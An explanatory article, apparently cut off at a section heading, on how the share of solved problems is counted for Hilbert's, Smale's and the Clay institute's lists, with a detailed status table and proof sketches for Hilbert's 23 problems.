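# How Much of the Famous Lists of Open Mathematical Problems Has Been Solved, and How Lists of AI Alignment Problems Compare

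## How to count what fraction of a problem list has been solved

Three lists of open, or unsolved, mathematical problems are well known outside mathematics: David Hilbert's from 1900, Steve Smale's from 1998 and the Clay Mathematics Institute's from 2000. Published sources disagree about how much of each list has been solved, and much of the disagreement is about how to count. Scientific American's *Hilbert Walked so the Clay Mathematics Institute Could Run* reports that several books and websites on Hilbert's problems each divided them into solved and open slightly differently.

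Hilbert presented ten problems in a lecture to the second International Congress of Mathematicians in Paris and expanded the list to 23 for publication (Simons Foundation, *Hilbert’s 23 Problems at ICM 2026*, 2026). Smale's *Mathematical Problems for the Next Century* (1998) set out 18 problems in reply to Vladimir Arnold, who had asked mathematicians, on behalf of the International Mathematical Union, for great problems for the coming century. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven problems, which *The Millennium Prize Problems* describes as classic questions that had resisted solution for many years. The three lists have 48 entries but only about 42 different problems. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, is on all three. Smale and the Clay institute share three more, and Smale also included half of Hilbert's sixteenth.

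Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. Researchers publish lists of open questions whose answers they think would help with that. An entry may be a theorem to prove, an experiment to run or a method to invent, and it may lack a closure criterion, which is a rule fixed in advance for what would count as solving it. Comparing progress on such a list with progress on Hilbert's requires a figure that means the same thing for both.

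### What can become of a problem

The completion rate is the share of a list's problems that count as resolved at a given date, under a stated counting rule. A problem is resolved when mathematicians accept a proof, a disproof or a proof that the thing asked for cannot exist. For example, Hilbert's tenth problem was to find a procedure for deciding whether a polynomial equation has whole-number solutions. Yuri Matiyasevich, using work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, resolved it by showing that no procedure can do this for every equation.

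A problem is partly resolved when it has been settled only for some cases or under one reading of the question. Smale's tenth problem, the closing lemma, was partly resolved when he listed it. The question is whether a slight change to a map can make a point that almost returns to its starting place return exactly. Charles Pugh had proved in 1967 that it can for one notion of "slight", but the general question for stricter notions was still open.

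A problem is ill-posed if it is too vague, or rests on too mistaken an assumption, for any result to count as the answer. For example, the only task set in Hilbert's 23rd problem is "Further development of the methods of the calculus of variations."

A statement is independent of a set of axioms when they can neither prove nor refute it. The standard example is the continuum hypothesis, Hilbert's first problem, which says that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. In work about 25 years apart, Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the usual axioms of set theory do not settle it.

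Hilbert gives some support for counting a proof of independence as a resolution. In his lecture *Mathematical Problems* (Hilbert, reprinted 2000), he held that every definite problem must allow an exact settlement, either by an answer or by a proof that no solution is possible. He named the attempt to prove Euclid's axiom of parallels among the old problems that had found "fully satisfactory and rigorous solutions" in the second way. Geometers had resolved it with an independence result, showing that the other axioms of geometry leave the parallel axiom undecided. By that precedent, the continuum hypothesis is settled too. Gödel disagreed, because he believed the hypothesis was false and looked for further axioms that would disprove it. The programme of the 2026 congress included a lecture by David Asperó and Ralf Schindler on work that continues this search.

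People also count some problems under more than one status. A tally in MacTutor's *David Hilbert's 23 Fundamental Problems* lists the sixteenth problem both as unresolved and as too vague ever to be solved, so its categories total 24 entries for 23 problems.

### The choices behind a completion rate

Several entries contain more than one question, so the fraction solved depends on whether and how they are split. The Riemann hypothesis is only part of Hilbert's eighth problem, as International Business Times notes in *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Even if a proof of the hypothesis is accepted, the eighth problem remains unresolved when counted as a whole, but splitting it gives one solved entry and at least one open one. Splitting also requires deciding what the parts are. In his sixth problem, Hilbert called for axioms for physics, particularly in two branches.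 Andrey Kolmogorov settled the first, probability, in 1930, according to the Simons Foundation. Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma recently completed the second, deriving fluid motion from the laws that govern a fluid's atoms. The sixth problem is solved if it consists of those two tasks, but far from solved if it covers the axiomatisation of all physics, including relativity and quantum theory.

A partial result can count as zero, half or one solved problem. MacTutor's tally of solved Hilbert problems is ten or seventeen, depending on whether disputed solutions count. Some problems on Smale's list were already partly solved when it appeared. Besides Pugh's theorem, Smale reported that others had settled the quadratic case of the real version of problem 11, on whether typical one-dimensional systems behave stably. Problem 15, on whether the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow always have smooth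 solutions, had a positive answer in two dimensions, and in three dimensions for short times. For problem 17, on solving systems of polynomial equations quickly on average, Smale and Mike Shub had proved everything except that a single "uniform" algorithm works for equations of all degrees. At half credit each, these four problems put the list at 2 of 18, or 11%, when it was published. Any rate that includes partial credit therefore needs to exclude this starting score.

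The total number of problems can include or exclude ill-posed ones. Including them keeps the solved rate below 100%. MacTutor's tally, for example, counts three of Hilbert's 23 problems as vague, which caps the rate at 87%. Excluding them requires someone to decide which problems are vague, and that person can decide after seeing which ones mathematicians made no progress on. However, Jeremy Gray, a historian of mathematics, told the Simons Foundation that Hilbert's loosest questions are "vague for a purpose", and vagueness does give later mathematicians room to find the right version of a question.

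Whether to count vague entries depends on what the rate is for. Leaving them out works better for measuring how often a clearly stated question gets answered. They should be included when guessing how much of a new list will ever be resolved, since a new list will also have vague entries and people won't yet agree on which ones they are. The first criterion for Smale's list was a simple statement, preferably a mathematically precise one, yet its last problem is "What are the limits of intelligence, both artificial and human?" Smale remarked that there can be no unique model of intelligence.

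Someone must also decide whether a solution counts. MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems* gives each problem two statuses, the Clay Mathematics Institute's and the mathematical one. Only the Poincaré conjecture is solved by the institute's status, which is one problem of seven (14%). The mathematical status also lists the Riemann hypothesis as solved, after a computer-checked proof of November 2026 (29%). It lists a "proposed solution" for the Navier–Stokes problem, which a lenient judge might count too (43%). The statuses differ partly because the institute doesn't consider a solution until two years after publication, under its *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* (2018).

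The exact wording of a problem matters here too. The Navier–Stokes solution that OpenAI announced in September 2026 has an outside force pushing the fluid. The Clay institute's statement permits this, as Hindustan Times explains in *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, but the equation that Smale wrote down contains no such force. If the proof holds, it could close the entry on one list and leave its namesake on the other open. (A paper of November 2026 claims the result without a force, but its authors have yet to release data that others need to check it.)

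The last choice is how to measure the time a problem took to solve. The count can start when somebody first posed the problem or when it went on a list. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, 167 years before the November 2026 proof. Counting from Hilbert's list gives 126 years, from Smale's 28 and from the Clay institute's 26. The range is proportionally wider for the Poincaré conjecture, on whether a certain property singles out the three-dimensional sphere. Henri Poincaré posed it in 1904, and Grigori Perelman posted his proof in 2002 and 2003, almost a century later but within three years of the Clay announcement. Counting until the institute's award in 2010 adds seven years.

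Even within one list, the problems vary widely in age. Smale took problem 5 essentially from a paper he had co-written in 1997, problem 12 from his own work of 1967, problem 6 from a 1941 book on celestial mechanics and problem 1 from Riemann. When he published his list, these problems were between one and 139 years old. The time from listing to solution can arguably even be negative. According to Scientific American, somebody had solved Hilbert's third problem before Hilbert stated it, but had not published the solution.

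The choice of clock doesn't affect the completion rate at a fixed date, but it changes every measure of speed, such as the share of problems resolved within 25 years or the hazard rate (the chance that a problem still open is resolved in the coming year).

### A worked example

Suppose an institute published ten problems in 2000, and several people count how many have been solved by 2026. Problems 1, 2 and 3 have solutions that nobody disputes. Problem 4 is independent of the usual axioms. Problem 5 has two parts, one settled and one open. Problem 6 has been proved only in special cases. Problem 7 has a full proof that specialists accept but the institute has not yet accepted. Problem 8 is too vague to have an answer, and problems 9 and 10 are open.

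The strict rule in the table counts each numbered problem once and gives credit only for complete solutions that the institute accepts. It gives no credit for independence proofs and keeps the vague problem in the denominator. Each of the next six rows changes one part of this rule.

| Counting rule | Resolved | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| Strict, but the vague problem leaves the denominator | 3 of 9 | 33% |
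| Strict, but the two parts of problem 5 count separately | 4 of 11 | 36% |
| Strict, but partial results (problems 5 and 6) earn half a mark | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| Strict, but partial results earn a full mark | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| Strict, but specialists decide | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| Strict, but independence counts as an answer | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| Lenient throughout, with full marks for partial results and problem 5 whole | 7 of 9 | 78% |
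| Lenient throughout, with problem 5 split | 7 of 10 | 70% |

The same state of knowledge can give a rate anywhere from 30% to 78%, depending on the counting rule. No single change to the rule moves the strict figure by more than 20 points, and most move it by ten or less, but the changes add up. The effect of one change can also depend on the others. Splitting problem 5 raises the strict rate, because the settled half now counts as solved, but lowers the lenient rate, because the problem already had full credit and the split adds its open half to the denominator. Anyone publishing a rate therefore has to state the whole rule, not just call the rate conservative or generous. One disputed entry changes the rate by ten points on a list this short, by about four on Hilbert's list, by between five and six on Smale's and by fourteen on the Clay institute's.

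How quickly problems seem to get solved depends on whether the wait is counted from the list's publication or from when each problem was first posed. Suppose that, of the three undisputed problems, problem 1 was posed in 1990 and solved in 2005, problem 2 in 1950 and 2010, and problem 3 in 1900 and 2002. All three were solved within 25 years of the list's publication, which is 30% of the ten, after an average wait of just under six years. Only problem 1 was solved within 25 years of being posed, which is 10%, and the average wait was 59 years. Both averages leave out the problems still open, whose waits have no end date yet. Statisticians call such waits censored, and leaving them out makes problems seem to be solved faster than they are.

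### Why a list is not a random sample

A completion rate describes the problems on a list. It would estimate the chance that an open problem in general will be solved only if the problems had been drawn at random, and the lists' authors explain that they were not. Hilbert wanted a problem to be "difficult in order to entice us, yet not completely inaccessible". Smale's three criteria were a simple statement, preferably with a yes-or-no answer; personal acquaintance with the problem; and a belief that the question, or even attempts at it, would matter to mathematics. The Clay institute's advisory board consulted leading experts and looked for questions that had long gone unsolved.

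These criteria bias the rate in opposite directions. Hilbert's requirement that a problem be accessible should raise the rate, because it excludes questions nobody could start on. Choosing problems because they have long resisted solution should lower it. Hilbert observed that each age solves the previous age's problems or casts them aside as profitless, so a question still open and still admired after decades is harder than the typical question of its time. The Riemann hypothesis had been open for 41 years when Hilbert chose it and 141 when the Clay institute did. The lists alone don't show which effect is larger. To find out, one would need to follow problems that nobody put on a famous list.

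A problem on a famous list may also be solved sooner than an equally hard unlisted one, because the attention draws in people who would otherwise have worked on something else. Hilbert's student Hermann Weyl said that solving one of the 23 problems admitted a mathematician to an "honors class", and since 2000 seven problems have each carried a million-dollar prize.

An author's tastes also matter, because they make the outcomes of different entries depend on each other. Smale chose problems he knew personally, so five consecutive ones, 10 to 14, are in dynamical systems (the study of how things change over time), where he had worked for decades. Several others concern the speed of algorithms and are logically linked. Smale and Shub proved that a yes to problem 4, on the number of whole-number zeros of a polynomial, would establish the complex-number version of the conjecture in problem 3,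 that P and NP are different. One theorem could therefore resolve problem 4 and part of problem 3. Because of such links, Smale's 18 problems provide less evidence about how often problems get solved than 18 unrelated ones would.

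## Hilbert's 23 problems: how many are solved, and when

Hilbert gave his lecture at the Sorbonne on 8 August 1900. The organisers of the congress had expected about 1,000 people, but only 250 came. According to the Simons Foundation, the mathematician Charlotte Angas Scott described the discussion afterwards as "desultory". Hilbert presented ten problems that day, numbers 1, 2, 6, 7, 8, 13, 16, 19, 21 and 22 of the published list. The other 13 appeared only in print, first in German and then, in 1902, in Mary Frances Winston Newson's English translation. He also drafted a 24th problem, which asked for a criterion of simplicity in proofs, but left it out. The historian Rüdiger Thiele found it in Hilbert's notes in 2000.

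Hilbert wrote that he had mostly chosen problems "as definite and special as possible", because he thought these attract mathematicians most and have the most lasting influence. He counted a problem as solved once somebody had derived the answer from exactly stated assumptions in a finite number of logical steps. He also wanted problems to force mathematicians to build new theory, which would then supply new problems.

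Many of Hilbert's 23 problems are not stated precisely. MacTutor attributes this partly to when he posed them. In 1900 mathematicians had no agreed axioms for set theory, no general concept of a topological space and no definition of an algorithm, so Hilbert lacked the language to make some of his questions precise.

The table lists all 23 problems, with statuses from the Simons Foundation's *Solved, Unsolved and Unsolvable* (June 2026). The last column gives the result that settled each problem or came closest to settling it. Several entries mention number fields, which are number systems made by adding roots of a polynomial to the fractions.

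| No. | What the problem asks | Status, June 2026 | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is any set larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers? | Complicated | Gödel (1940) and Cohen (1963): the usual axioms don't settle it |
| 2 | Prove that the axioms of arithmetic never lead to a contradiction | Complicated | Gödel (1931): arithmetic cannot prove this about itself |
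| 3 | Can one always cut up a polyhedron and rebuild it as any other of equal volume? | Resolved | Dehn (1900): no |
| 4 | Describe the geometries in which a straight line is the shortest path | Too vague | None |
| 5 | Are continuous groups of transformations automatically smooth enough for calculus? | Resolved for some cases | Gleason, Montgomery and Zippin (early 1950s): yes, on the usual reading |
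| 6 | Put physics on an axiomatic footing | Resolved for some cases | Kolmogorov's axioms for probability (published 1933); Deng, Hani and Ma on fluids (2025) |
| 7 | Is a^b transcendental when a and b are algebraic, a is not 0 or 1, and b is irrational? | Resolved | Gelfond and Schneider (1934): yes |
| 8 | Settle the Riemann hypothesis and other questions about primes | Unresolved | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis (November 2026); the rest is open |
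| 9 | Find the most general reciprocity law, a rule about which equations have solutions modulo a prime, in any number field | Complicated | Artin's law for one class of extensions (1920s) |
| 10 | Find a procedure that decides whether a polynomial equation has whole-number solutions | Resolved | Matiyasevich (1970): no such procedure exists |
| 11 | Classify quadratic forms, such as x² + 4xy + y², over any number field | Resolved for some cases | Hasse (1924) |
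| 12 | Extend Kronecker's theorem on extensions of the fractions to other number fields | Unresolved | Special cases only |
| 13 | Can functions of two variables solve the general seventh-degree equation? | Resolved for some cases | Kolmogorov and Arnold (1957): yes, for continuous functions |
| 14 | Do certain systems of polynomials always have finitely many building blocks? | Resolved | Nagata (1959): no |
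| 15 | Make Schubert's methods for counting geometric figures rigorous | Complicated | Duan and Zhao (2020), disputed |
| 16 | Describe the shapes of algebraic curves and the cycles of polynomial systems | Unresolved | Low-degree cases only |
| 17 | Is every function that is never negative a sum of squares? | Resolved | Artin (1927): yes |
| 18 | Three questions on symmetry, tiling and sphere packing | Resolved | Bieberbach (1910), Reinhardt (1928), Hales (1998) |
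| 19 | Are the solutions of regular problems in the calculus of variations always analytic (very smooth)? | Complicated | De Giorgi and Nash (1957): yes |
| 20 | Do such problems always have solutions, given suitable boundary conditions? | Complicated | Many cases, no single deciding result |
| 21 | Do differential equations of a certain type always exist with prescribed behaviour around given points? | Resolved | Bolibrukh (1990): no |
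| 22 | Represent curves by single-valued functions of a parameter | Resolved for some cases | Poincaré and Koebe (1907) |
| 23 | Develop the calculus of variations further | Complicated | None possible |

### The problems with clear answers

Problem 3 was the first to be solved. In the plane, one can cut any polygon into pieces and reassemble them into any other polygon of the same area. Hilbert asked whether the same holds for polyhedra of equal volume. His student Max Dehn proved in 1900 that it doesn't, before the written version of the lecture came out.

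Dehn's proof uses a quantity D that cutting cannot change. It starts with a function f that assigns a number to every angle, so that f(α + β) = f(α) + f(β) and f(180°) = 0. Each edge of a polyhedron contributes its length times f of the angle between the two faces that meet there, and D is the sum of these products. If a cut divides an edge or its angle, the parts add up to the same product as before. If a cut creates a new edge, the angles around it add up to 180° or 360°, so it contributes nothing. Every angle between faces of a cube is 90°, and f(90°) must be zero, so a cube has D = 0. In a regular tetrahedron the angle is about 70.5°, which is not a rational multiple of 180°, so f can be chosen to make D nonzero. A regular tetrahedron therefore cannot be cut into polyhedral pieces that reassemble into a cube.

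In 1927 Emil Artin solved problem 17 by proving that every polynomial that is never negative is a sum of squares of rational functions. Hilbert already knew that squares of polynomials are not enough. Theodore Motzkin later gave the standard example, x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1, which is never negative. If it were a sum of squares of polynomials, those polynomials could contain only the terms 1, xy, x²y and xy². The x²y² term would then come only from squaring the xy terms, so its coefficient could not be negative.

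Hilbert's question allowed rational functions, meaning one polynomial divided by another, and these do work for Motzkin's example. Multiplying it by (x² + y²)² gives x²y²(x² + y² + 1)(x² + y² − 2)² + (x² − y²)², which expands into a sum of four squares. Dividing by (x² + y²)² then gives a sum of four squares of rational functions. Artin proved that something like this is always possible. He argued that if a function is not a sum of squares, one can order all rational functions, much as one orders numbers, so that this function is below zero. He then showed that it must be negative at some actual point.

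Problem 7 concerns transcendental numbers, which are not roots of any polynomial with whole-number coefficients. Most numbers are transcendental, but it is usually hard to prove that a particular one is. Hilbert asked whether powers such as 2^√2 are transcendental, and in 1934 Aleksandr Gelfond and Theodor Schneider independently proved that they all are.

Schneider argued by contradiction. If a^b were algebraic, the function a^z would take algebraic values at every point z = m + nb, where m and n are whole numbers. These points are all different because b is irrational. Schneider built a nonzero polynomial in z and a^z that vanishes at many of these points, and showed that it would then have to vanish at more and more of them, until it was zero everywhere. This is impossible, because only the zero polynomial is zero everywhere.

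Problem 14 grew out of Hilbert's early work on invariants, which are polynomials that stay the same under a given set of transformations. For example, any polynomial that doesn't change when x and y swap places can be built from x + y and xy. Hilbert had proved that in many such cases a finite set of polynomials is enough to build all the invariants, and he asked whether the same was true of a broader class. Masayoshi Nagata presented a counterexample at a congress in 1958, though the Simons Foundation dates it to 1959. His example needed many variables. In 2005 Shigeru Kuroda found one with three, which is the fewest possible because Oscar Zariski had proved in 1954 that the answer is yes for one or two.

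Yuri Matiyasevich solved problem 10 by proving that no general procedure can determine whether a polynomial equation with integer coefficients has integer solutions. Nobody could have proved this before the 1930s, when Alan Turing and others defined exactly what a procedure is. Trying numbers will find a solution of x² + y² = 5, such as 1 and 2. The same search might go on forever if an equation has no solutions, and there is no general rule for when to stop.

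Turing had shown that no algorithm can tell, for every computer program, whether the program will ever stop. Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson then translated programs into equations that contain powers with variable exponents, such as 2^x. Matiyasevich supplied the missing step by expressing such powers with ordinary polynomials. Therefore, for every program there is a polynomial equation that has a whole-number solution exactly when the program stops. An algorithm that could tell whether any polynomial equation has a whole-number solution could also tell which programs stop, so it cannot exist.

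The answer depends on which numbers are allowed as solutions. With complex numbers, every polynomial equation that contains a variable has a solution, so there is nothing to decide. Two groups have extended Matiyasevich's conclusion to a broader range of number systems, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Proofs Probe the Limits of Mathematical Truth* (2025). In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof by one of its models that no algorithm works for fractions either, according to Globes' *As AI cos make math breakthroughs not everyone is cheering*. Hilbert asked about whole numbers, so neither result changes the status of his problem.

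Problem 18 has three parts, and the first and last answers came 88 years apart. The first part is whether there are only finitely many kinds of repeating symmetry in a space of any given dimension (the plane has 17). Ludwig Bieberbach proved in 1910 that there are. The second is whether some polyhedron can fill space with copies of itself, but only in arrangements where the copies are not all interchangeable by symmetry. Karl Reinhardt found one in 1928.

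The third part is to find the densest way to pack equal spheres. Thomas Hales proved in 1998 that no packing is denser than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. His proof depended on computer calculations too long for a person to check. According to the Simons Foundation, it took about another two decades to formally verify the full proof.

The Simons Foundation counts these six problems as resolved, along with problem 21, which mathematicians had wrongly thought settled for most of the 20th century. The answer to four of the seven was "no" (3, 10, 14 and 21). Hilbert had expected that only for problem 3. He asked for a procedure in problem 10, a proof of finiteness in problem 14 and a proof of existence in problem 21, and none of the three exists. Counting only the kind of answer Hilbert requested would leave four of the 23 problems solved, or 17%.

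### How long the answers took

| Problem | Answer | Year | Years after 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | 1900 | 0 |
| 17 | Yes | 1927 | 27 |
| 7 | Yes | 1934 | 34 |
| 14 | No | 1959 | 59 |
| 10 | No | 1970 | 70 |
| 21 | No | 1990 | 90 |
| 18 | Yes to two parts; densest packing confirmed | 1998 | 98 |

The median wait for these seven is 59 years and the mean is 54. With so few data points, small choices about how to date or count the problems can change the median a lot. Dating Nagata's result to 1958 lowers it only to 58. But if problem 18 counts as three problems, with waits of 10, 28 and 98 years, the median falls to 34. It also falls to 34 if problem 21 is dated to 1908, when Josip Plemelj published a solution that mathematicians still accepted in the 1980s, before Andrei Bolibrukh found a counterexample.

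These waits are all counted from 1900. Johannes Kepler proposed the answer to the sphere-packing part of problem 18 in 1611, so that part took 387 years to solve.

The 59-year median leaves out the 16 problems that the Simons Foundation doesn't mark as resolved. By its count, one of the 23 problems was resolved within 25 years (4%), three within 50 (13%), five within 75 (22%) and seven within 100 (30%). More than half remain unresolved after 126 years, so the median wait for the whole list is longer than that.

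These figures also give an estimate of the hazard rate, the chance that an open problem is resolved in a given year. The seven resolved problems were open for a combined 378 years and the other 16 for 126 years each, which makes 2,394 problem-years in total. Seven resolutions in that time is about 0.3% a year, or one in 340. No problem on the list has joined the resolved group since 1998, which is unsurprising even if the rate has not fallen. At 0.3% a year, the 16 remaining problems would have produced only about one resolution between 2000 and 2026.

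### What is still open

The Simons Foundation's three unresolved problems are 8, 12 and 16. Its list came out before November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's AI model Claude. Two groups of specialists in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, expressed full confidence in the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026). But Alpöge doesn't yet fully understand it, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* (2026).

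Two other parts of problem 8 remain unsolved. Hilbert asked when an equation ax + by + c = 0, with whole-number coefficients that share no common factor, has solutions with x and y both prime. The case x − y = 2 is the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. The case x + y = N, for even N, is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. Yitang Zhang proved in 2013 that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within some fixed distance of each other, and others have since reduced the distance, but not to two. Hilbert also asked mathematicians to extend results about the primes to number fields. Erich Hecke did much of this in 1917, but a version of the Riemann hypothesis for all number fields is still unproved.

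Problem 12 is to generalize Kronecker's theorem that the values of the exponential function generate a whole class of extensions of the rational numbers. Hilbert wanted functions that do the same for every other number field, and mathematicians have found them only for some.

Problem 16 combines two problems from different branches of mathematics. The first is about the curve formed by all points where a polynomial in x and y equals zero. Such a curve can have several separate pieces, many of them closed loops called ovals. In 1876 Axel Harnack proved that a curve of degree n has at most (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 + 1 pieces in the projective plane, which is the ordinary plane with points at infinity added. This gives a maximum of 11 pieces for degree 6 and 22 for degree 8. Hilbert asked how the pieces can be arranged. One oval can lie inside another or beside it, but not every arrangement is possible.

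In 1906, Virginia Ragsdale, who worked on this part of the problem for her dissertation, conjectured a limit on how many ovals of certain types a curve could have. The conjecture was refuted in 1979. Mathematicians now have complete lists of the possible arrangements for curves up to degree 7, but not for degree 8.

The second half concerns systems in which polynomials in x and y give the speed and direction of a moving point. Sometimes the point spirals towards a closed loop, called a limit cycle. A system with polynomials of degree 1 has no limit cycles, and Hilbert asked for the largest possible number at each higher degree. No one has found an upper limit even for degree 2, although systems with four limit cycles are known. Any single system has only finitely many, but this doesn't answer Hilbert's question, because there may be no largest number across all systems of degree 2.

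### Competing counts

The seven resolved problems are 30% of the 23, and other published counts are much higher. *Hilbert's problems* on Kris Yotam's wiki copies an encyclopaedia article as it stood in March 2026. It divides problem 6 into two parts and problem 8 into three, for a total of 26 entries. The 2025 version of the article counted whole problems. The table compares both versions with the Simons Foundation's count and MacTutor's. The last column counts partly resolved and disputed problems as resolved.

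| Count | Resolved | Partly resolved or disputed | Unresolved | Too vague | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simons Foundation, June 2026 | 7 of 23 | 5, plus 7 "complicated" | 3 | 1 | 30% | 52% |
| MacTutor | 10 of 23 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 43% | 74% |
| Encyclopaedia article, 2025 | 9 of 23 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 39% | 78% |
| Encyclopaedia article, March 2026 | 10 of 26 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 38% | 65% |

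The rates range from 30% to 78%, but the strict ones are all between 30% and 43%. Most of the spread comes from differences in how much credit partial or disputed answers get. The Simons Foundation's lenient rate would reach 83% if its seven "complicated" problems counted too. That would be too generous, since one of the seven is problem 23, which has no end point.

The encyclopaedia article's lenient rate fell from 78% to 65% in about a year, although no theorem was withdrawn. Splitting problems 6 and 8 accounts for part of the drop. The editors also became stricter and moved several problems from partly accepted to unresolved.

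The counts give similar shares of completely solved problems but disagree about which problems those are. The Simons Foundation, MacTutor and the March 2026 article all mark six as resolved: 3, 7, 10, 14, 17 and 21. That is 26% of the list, and it is the safest figure for completely solved problems. Problems 11, 13, 18, 19 and 20 each count as resolved in at least one of the three sources, and including them would bring the total to 11, or 48%.

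Some of these five disagreements have little to do with mathematics. MacTutor places problem 18 among the disputed ones because Hales used a computer, an objection that the later formal verification largely resolves. The Simons Foundation groups problems 19, 20 and 23 under one status, "complicated", even though problem 19 was answered in 1957. Marking problem 19 separately as solved would raise the foundation's strict rate to 35%.

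The disagreement over problem 20 is harder to explain. MacTutor lists it as solved by consensus and the March 2026 article lists it as unresolved, although both classifications rest on the same theorems, which establish that solutions exist in many cases but not in all. Hilbert asked whether every regular problem of this kind has a solution if the notion of a solution may be extended where necessary, but he did not specify how far it could be extended.

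A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would raise the 26-part count to 11 resolved entries, or 42%, but the Simons Foundation's figure would stay at 30%.

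## Hilbert problems that were vague, undecidable or wrongly thought solved

The Simons Foundation marks seven of Hilbert's 23 problems as resolved and three as unresolved, which leaves 13 that fit neither description. Two of the other ten belong with those 13, because Hilbert made mistakes in stating problem 12 and mathematicians accepted a wrong answer to problem 21 for about 80 years.

### Questions without the expected kind of answer

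Problem 1 is about how many real numbers there are. Mathematicians write the infinite sizes in order as ℵ₀, ℵ₁, ℵ₂ and so on, where ℵ₀ is the size of the set of whole numbers. Georg Cantor proved in 1873 that there are more than ℵ₀ real numbers. The continuum hypothesis is that there are exactly ℵ₁ real numbers.

In 1938 Kurt Gödel showed that the usual axioms of set theory cannot refute the continuum hypothesis. He built a restricted universe of sets in stages, where each stage adds only the sets that a formula can define from the stage before. The usual axioms and the continuum hypothesis all hold in this universe, so the axioms could refute the hypothesis only if they were inconsistent.

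In 1963 Paul Cohen showed that the axioms cannot prove the continuum hypothesis either. His method, called forcing, starts with a model of the axioms and adds new sets to it. In the simplest case the new set is an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s that avoids every regularity definable in the original model. For example, its even-numbered entries are not all equal, and somewhere it has 10,001 zeros in a row. Each such sequence gives a new real number. Adding ℵ₂ of them produces a model in which the axioms hold and the continuum hypothesis fails. Forcing can also make the number of reals ℵ₃, ℵ₁₅₅ or many other sizes.

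Whether this settles the problem depends on one's view of the axioms. Asperó and Schindler (2025), in *Forcing axioms and the continuum problem*, contrast two views. A formalist takes the usual axioms as the only source of truth about sets, and so concludes that the question has no answer. A realist believes that sets exist and that the axioms describe them incompletely, and so concludes that the question has an answer, which mathematicians need better axioms to find.

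David Asperó and Ralf Schindler argue that the formalist position is unstable. Even a formalist has to accept ordinary arithmetic, because a claim about what the axioms prove is a claim about finite strings of symbols. But some natural statements of arithmetic depend on whether infinite sets exist, and some statements about the simplest kind of infinite sets depend on whether far larger sets exist. Whether the continuum hypothesis is true is determined at a fairly low level of this hierarchy of larger and larger sets, so anyone who accepts the higher levels should accept that it is true or false. A formalist could reply that a proof that uses large sets shows only what follows from assuming they exist.

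Asperó and Schindler say the problem "may have a solution after all" in the abstract of their congress lecture of 24 July 2026, which appears in Mathematics Münster's *Looking back on ICM 2026* (2026). The obvious candidates for new axioms, which assert that extremely large infinite sets exist, cannot decide the question, because forcing can make the hypothesis true or false without disturbing those sets. Asperó and Schindler favour forcing axioms, under which, roughly, if suitable forcing could add a certain object, such an object already exists. The strongest such axiom, Martin's Maximum, implies that there are exactly ℵ₂ real numbers. There would then be one size of infinity between those of the whole numbers and the reals, so the continuum hypothesis would be false.

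Hugh Woodin had proposed a different axiom, (∗), which also gives ℵ₂. Asperó and Schindler (2019), in *Martin's Maximum++ implies Woodin's Axiom (∗)*, proved that a strengthened form of Martin's Maximum implies (∗). This supports ℵ₂, since two axioms from separate lines of research turned out to be compatible. It is not decisive, because no proof can resolve a disagreement about which axioms are natural. Woodin has since developed an account of set theory in which the continuum hypothesis is true. Woodin (2025), in *The equivalence of Axiom (∗)+ and Axiom (∗)++*, accepts Asperó and Schindler's theorem but says that the foundational issues arguably persist for a stronger version of his axiom.

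In the second half of Problem 1, which short summaries leave out, Hilbert wanted a proof that the real numbers can be well ordered, meaning arranged so that every non-empty subset has a first member. He hoped the proof would give an actual arrangement. Ernst Zermelo used the axiom of choice in 1904 to prove that such an arrangement exists, but his proof doesn't construct one.

Problem 2 was to prove that the axioms of arithmetic never lead to a contradiction. Hilbert had reduced the consistency of geometry to that of arithmetic, so arithmetic needed a direct proof. In the discussion after the lecture, Giuseppe Peano said that his colleagues had essentially solved the problem already, according to *A Sideways Look at Hilbert's Twenty-three Problems of 1900* (Grattan-Guinness, 2000). In the late 1920s Hilbert himself claimed that a proof was nearly complete. But in September 1930, the day before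 Hilbert told an audience in Königsberg, "We must know. We shall know," Gödel announced his first incompleteness theorem in the same city, as Glasman (2026) recounts in *The Rise and Fall of the Consistency Programme*.

Gödel's second theorem bears on problem 2. Gödel showed how to code statements and proofs as numbers, which let him write a statement G of arithmetic that amounts to "G has no proof from these axioms". If the axioms are consistent, they cannot prove G. This reasoning can be carried out within arithmetic, so the axioms do prove "if the axioms are consistent, then G". If consistent axioms also proved their own consistency, they would therefore prove G, which is impossible.

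That still allows a proof that uses something outside the axioms, and Gerhard Gentzen found one in 1936. He gave every proof in arithmetic a label from an ordered system that extends beyond the whole numbers. He showed that any proof of a contradiction could be turned into another with a smaller label. Repeating this would give labels that decrease forever, which is impossible in this system, so no proof of a contradiction exists.

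Mathematicians disagree about whether Gentzen's proof solves Hilbert's problem. Its only unusual assumption is that the labels, which are concrete finite expressions, cannot decrease forever. But by Gödel's theorem, ordinary arithmetic cannot prove that assumption, so the proof may not reassure anyone who already doubts arithmetic. In 1900 Hilbert asked for a "direct" proof without listing the permitted methods, which leaves room for Gentzen's. However, Hilbert's axioms covered the real numbers and Gentzen's proof covers only the whole numbers, so by Hilbert's wording Gentzen solved only part of the problem.

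### Problems without an end point

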